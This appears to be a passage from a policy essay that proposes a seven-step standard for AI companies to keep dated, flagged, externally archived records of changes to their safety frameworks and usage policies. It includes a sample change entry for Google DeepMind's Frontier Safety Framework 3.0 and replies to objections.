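*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores thirteen developers on 100 indicators, gives credit for a changelog for the model but not for policies. It also gives credit for a protocol on how the developer numbers and retires models. Nine indicators cover usage policies and model behaviour, including banned uses, enforcement statistics and differences between regions, but none requires earlier versions of a policy. A developer could therefore earn full marks for disclosing its usage policy even if it overwrote the text every month.

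### Models from other fields

Four existing systems keep dated copies of documents that their authors might want to change. They differ mainly in who holds the copy.

| System | Who holds the copy | Can the author alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Terms Archive | The archive, on a server in Bremen | No, though a redesigned page can stop the software from reading new versions |
| EU database of platform terms | The European Commission | No, with the same weakness |
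| Dated web standards | W3C, the standards body | A standard's editors cannot do so alone. W3C could, but its policy is to leave dated texts as they are, apart from small repairs |
| US company filings | The SEC | No. The company files an amendment, and the original stays public |

Open Terms Archive's great advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the companies. Its generative AI collection covers 56 documents, fewer than five per service. The collection is meant to show how providers regulate the use of their products, so safety frameworks and pages of commitments don't obviously belong in it. It also includes only English texts for the EU, so it could miss a rule that applies elsewhere. Volunteers can help the project restore "failing terms", presumably documents that its software can no longer collect. A research group at the University of Bremen reuses the data in its own archive,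 which gives some protection if the original project runs out of money.

The Commission's database works similarly for online platforms, and a public authority runs it. Neither system can record a company's reasons for a change, because the software captures only the published page.

W3C solves a different problem, how to cite a text that keeps changing. Each version of a web standard has a dated address, and a separate address always leads to the newest version. The top of each version links to both addresses, and usually to the previous version. If Anthropic's Transparency Hub had worked like this, the company's 2025 report to the OECD could have linked to the sections as they stood that April.

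The SEC's system is the strictest, and one of its rules covers changes to a company's own policy. American listed companies must report amendments to the code of ethics for their senior executives, normally within four business days, with the date and nature of the change. Technical and administrative edits are exempt. Companies must also report waivers, which excuse an executive from the code. A similar rule for usage policies would have required OpenAI to report its new power to exempt chosen partners, and to give notice each time it used that power.

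### A minimal standard in seven steps

Combining these models with the better practices of AI developers gives a fairly short list of requirements.

1. Scope. The company keeps a public register of every document in which it states how it will handle its models' risks, how the models should behave or what customers may do with them. Adding or removing a document requires an entry.
2. Permanent address. Each version has an address that always leads to that exact text. Another address leads to the newest version.
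3. Version and dates. Each text shows a version number, the day of publication and the day it takes effect. No version takes effect before the company publishes it.
4. Full redline. The company marks every change since the previous version. After a rewrite, it adds a table that follows each old commitment to its new place, or records its removal.
5. Reasons. For each substantive change, the entry gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason.
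6. Weakening flag. The entry flags any change that lets the company do something it had ruled out, skip something it had promised, or permit customers something it had banned. Doubtful cases get the flag.
7. Outside copy. On the day of publication, the company sends the text, redline and entry to an organisation that it does not control, which records the date of receipt and makes them public.

Anthropic already does most of steps 2 to 5 for its scaling policy, but no major developer is known to do steps 1, 6 or 7. SaferAI found a similar pattern in the content of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, while the highest-scoring company got 34%. Companies could also improve their record-keeping a good deal by copying each other.

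The table in step 4 is meant for rewrites like version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a small precedent. It changed most of its indicators and includes a map from the old set to the new one. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were completely new, and the other 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The map makes it clear that a company's 2025 score isn't comparable with its 2024 score. An equivalent for version 3.0 would have had a line for the pause commitment and another for radiological and nuclear risks.

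Step 6 flags a change based only on what the new text permits, not on the company's motives, because a company that asks itself whether it meant to weaken a promise will usually conclude that it didn't. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to having external red teams (outsiders who attack a system to find its flaws) test its safeguards. In its August framework, it wrote that it "may" give "vetted and qualified" red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Although the new description of the teams is stricter than February's, which required only "qualified" ones, xAI could now arrange no external testing at all without breaking its word, so the change would be flagged.

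The outside copy in step 7 stops the company from quietly replacing an old text, and the receipt proves when the text existed. The holder could be a university library, a regulator or a project like Open Terms Archive. It should have secure funding, because volunteers' records tend to lapse. *AI companies' commitments* introduced an outside inventory of the companies' promises on the website AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute reports that the site was last updated in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

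A waiting period of, say, thirty days could be required before a flagged change takes effect. Outsiders could then object while the company might still change its mind, and a company could not loosen a rule the week before releasing a model that would have broken it. This goes beyond record-keeping, though, and a company facing a real emergency would need an exception.

### An entry for Google DeepMind's third framework

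The entry below covers most of what the standard would have required when Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It is based on Stelling and colleagues, who give the old and new wording of several passages, except for the last line, which comes from Google's announcement.

*Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0. Replaces version 2.0 of February 2025. Published September 2025. Effective date: Google to supply. Flagged changes: seven.*

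| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Four named sources of evidence, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring", with no list | Weakened |
| Safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) | Google "will" update them through red-teaming and new threat models | Google "may" update them if monitoring makes this necessary | Weakened |
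| Competitors | No provision | Google may justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors already pose | Weakened |
| Review | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Weakened |
| Threshold for AI research | Substantial acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as the example | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Weakened, doubtful |
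| Cyber thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | Weakened, doubtful |
| Threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specific examples, such as a self-replicating agent | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Weakened, doubtful |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | New threshold | Strengthened |

The three doubtful lines show why the standard needs a default. Google could plausibly argue that a doubling was only ever an example, and that one clear cyber threshold is easier to apply than two. But without the 2020–2024 baseline, Google can choose which years to compare with, which it could not do before. A reader who sees the flag can compare both texts and decide that Google is right, but most readers would never look at them without the flag.

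Google could also reply that its practice had not changed and the same three councils still reviewed every decision. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public text. The flag would still be correct, because it concerns what outsiders can hold Google to. If the councils still review every decision, Google can say so in the entry in one sentence.

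The draft lacks the reasons, which only Google can supply. They can be short, and they are useful partly because readers can check whether they fit the change. For the AI research threshold, Google might have written, "The 2020–2024 baseline will soon be out of date." That would be a sensible reason to set a new baseline, but not to leave the period undefined, and a critic could have pointed this out in September 2025.

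### Objections and replies

A history of security policies could help thieves by showing which defences a company had dropped. Companies should be able to redact such details, as the state laws and Anthropic's proposal both allow. Once a sensitive passage has been published, a redline adds little to the danger, because anyone who saved the old text can make one.

Some policies also depend on lists that companies never publish, such as Anthropic's list of weapons capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Each time such a list changes, the company could add random characters to it and publish a dated hash of the result. The random characters would prevent anyone from checking guesses against the hash. Outsiders would learn that the list had changed but not how, and the company could later prove to a regulator which list had applied.

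Another worry is that trivial edits would bury important changes. ConductAtlas's false alarms about rotated links on OpenAI's pages show how quickly this can happen when software reports everything. Under the standard, small edits appear only in the redline and only substantive ones need an entry, so readers with little time can read just the entries. Companies will sometimes misclassify a substantive edit as a small one, but others can catch the mistake in the redline. The SEC's exemption for technical amendments also relies on the company's judgement, though a company that judges badly must answer to a regulator.

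Company lawyers will probably dislike the flag most. An entry that says "weakened" is easy to quote in a lawsuit, and under laws that punish misleading statements but not omissions, silence may look safer. The objection is partly right, because an honest entry does give opponents a convenient summary. But it tells them little they couldn't find anyway, since a court can order the company to hand over its old drafts. A false "clarification" would look worse than either an honest entry or silence. Legislators could help by providing that a flag is not an admission that the company broke a promise or acted carelessly. Without such protection, companies will probably write the flags as narrowly as they can.

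The most serious objection is that companies would promise less, because a framework with no definite commitments would never be flagged for weakening one. Legal penalties already encourage companies to promise less, and a public list of weakened promises could add to that pressure. It would also be unfair if a company that made twenty promises and weakened three looked worse than one that made none.

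The standard discourages companies from thinning out existing promises, because doing so would produce a long list of flags. It does not address companies that start with a vague text. Dealing with those requires people to judge the content as well as the record, as the scoring schemes already do. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave an F for safety frameworks to Mistral and DeepSeek, which have published no framework. A scorer could also report flagged changes as a share of all commitments, so that a company would not look bad just because it had made many commitments.

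People will also disagree about which documents count as relevant to safety. Google might say that its AI principles are a statement of values, and OpenAI could say that its safety page is an introduction for the public. System prompts are even harder to classify, because companies change them often and mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, yet the changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 plainly mattered. A register would have to answer the question of what to include, which METR and SaferAI can avoid because they study one kind of document.

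A workable rule might be to include any page that makes a commitment an outsider could accuse the company of breaking. Google's principles would have qualified in 2018, because they listed applications the company would not pursue. Pages that rarely change also take little work to include. For system prompts, a plain Git repository without written reasons would probably be enough, as long as the company updates it the day a prompt changes. If a company still leaves out a document that its critics consider important, anyone can see from the public register that it is missing and ask why.
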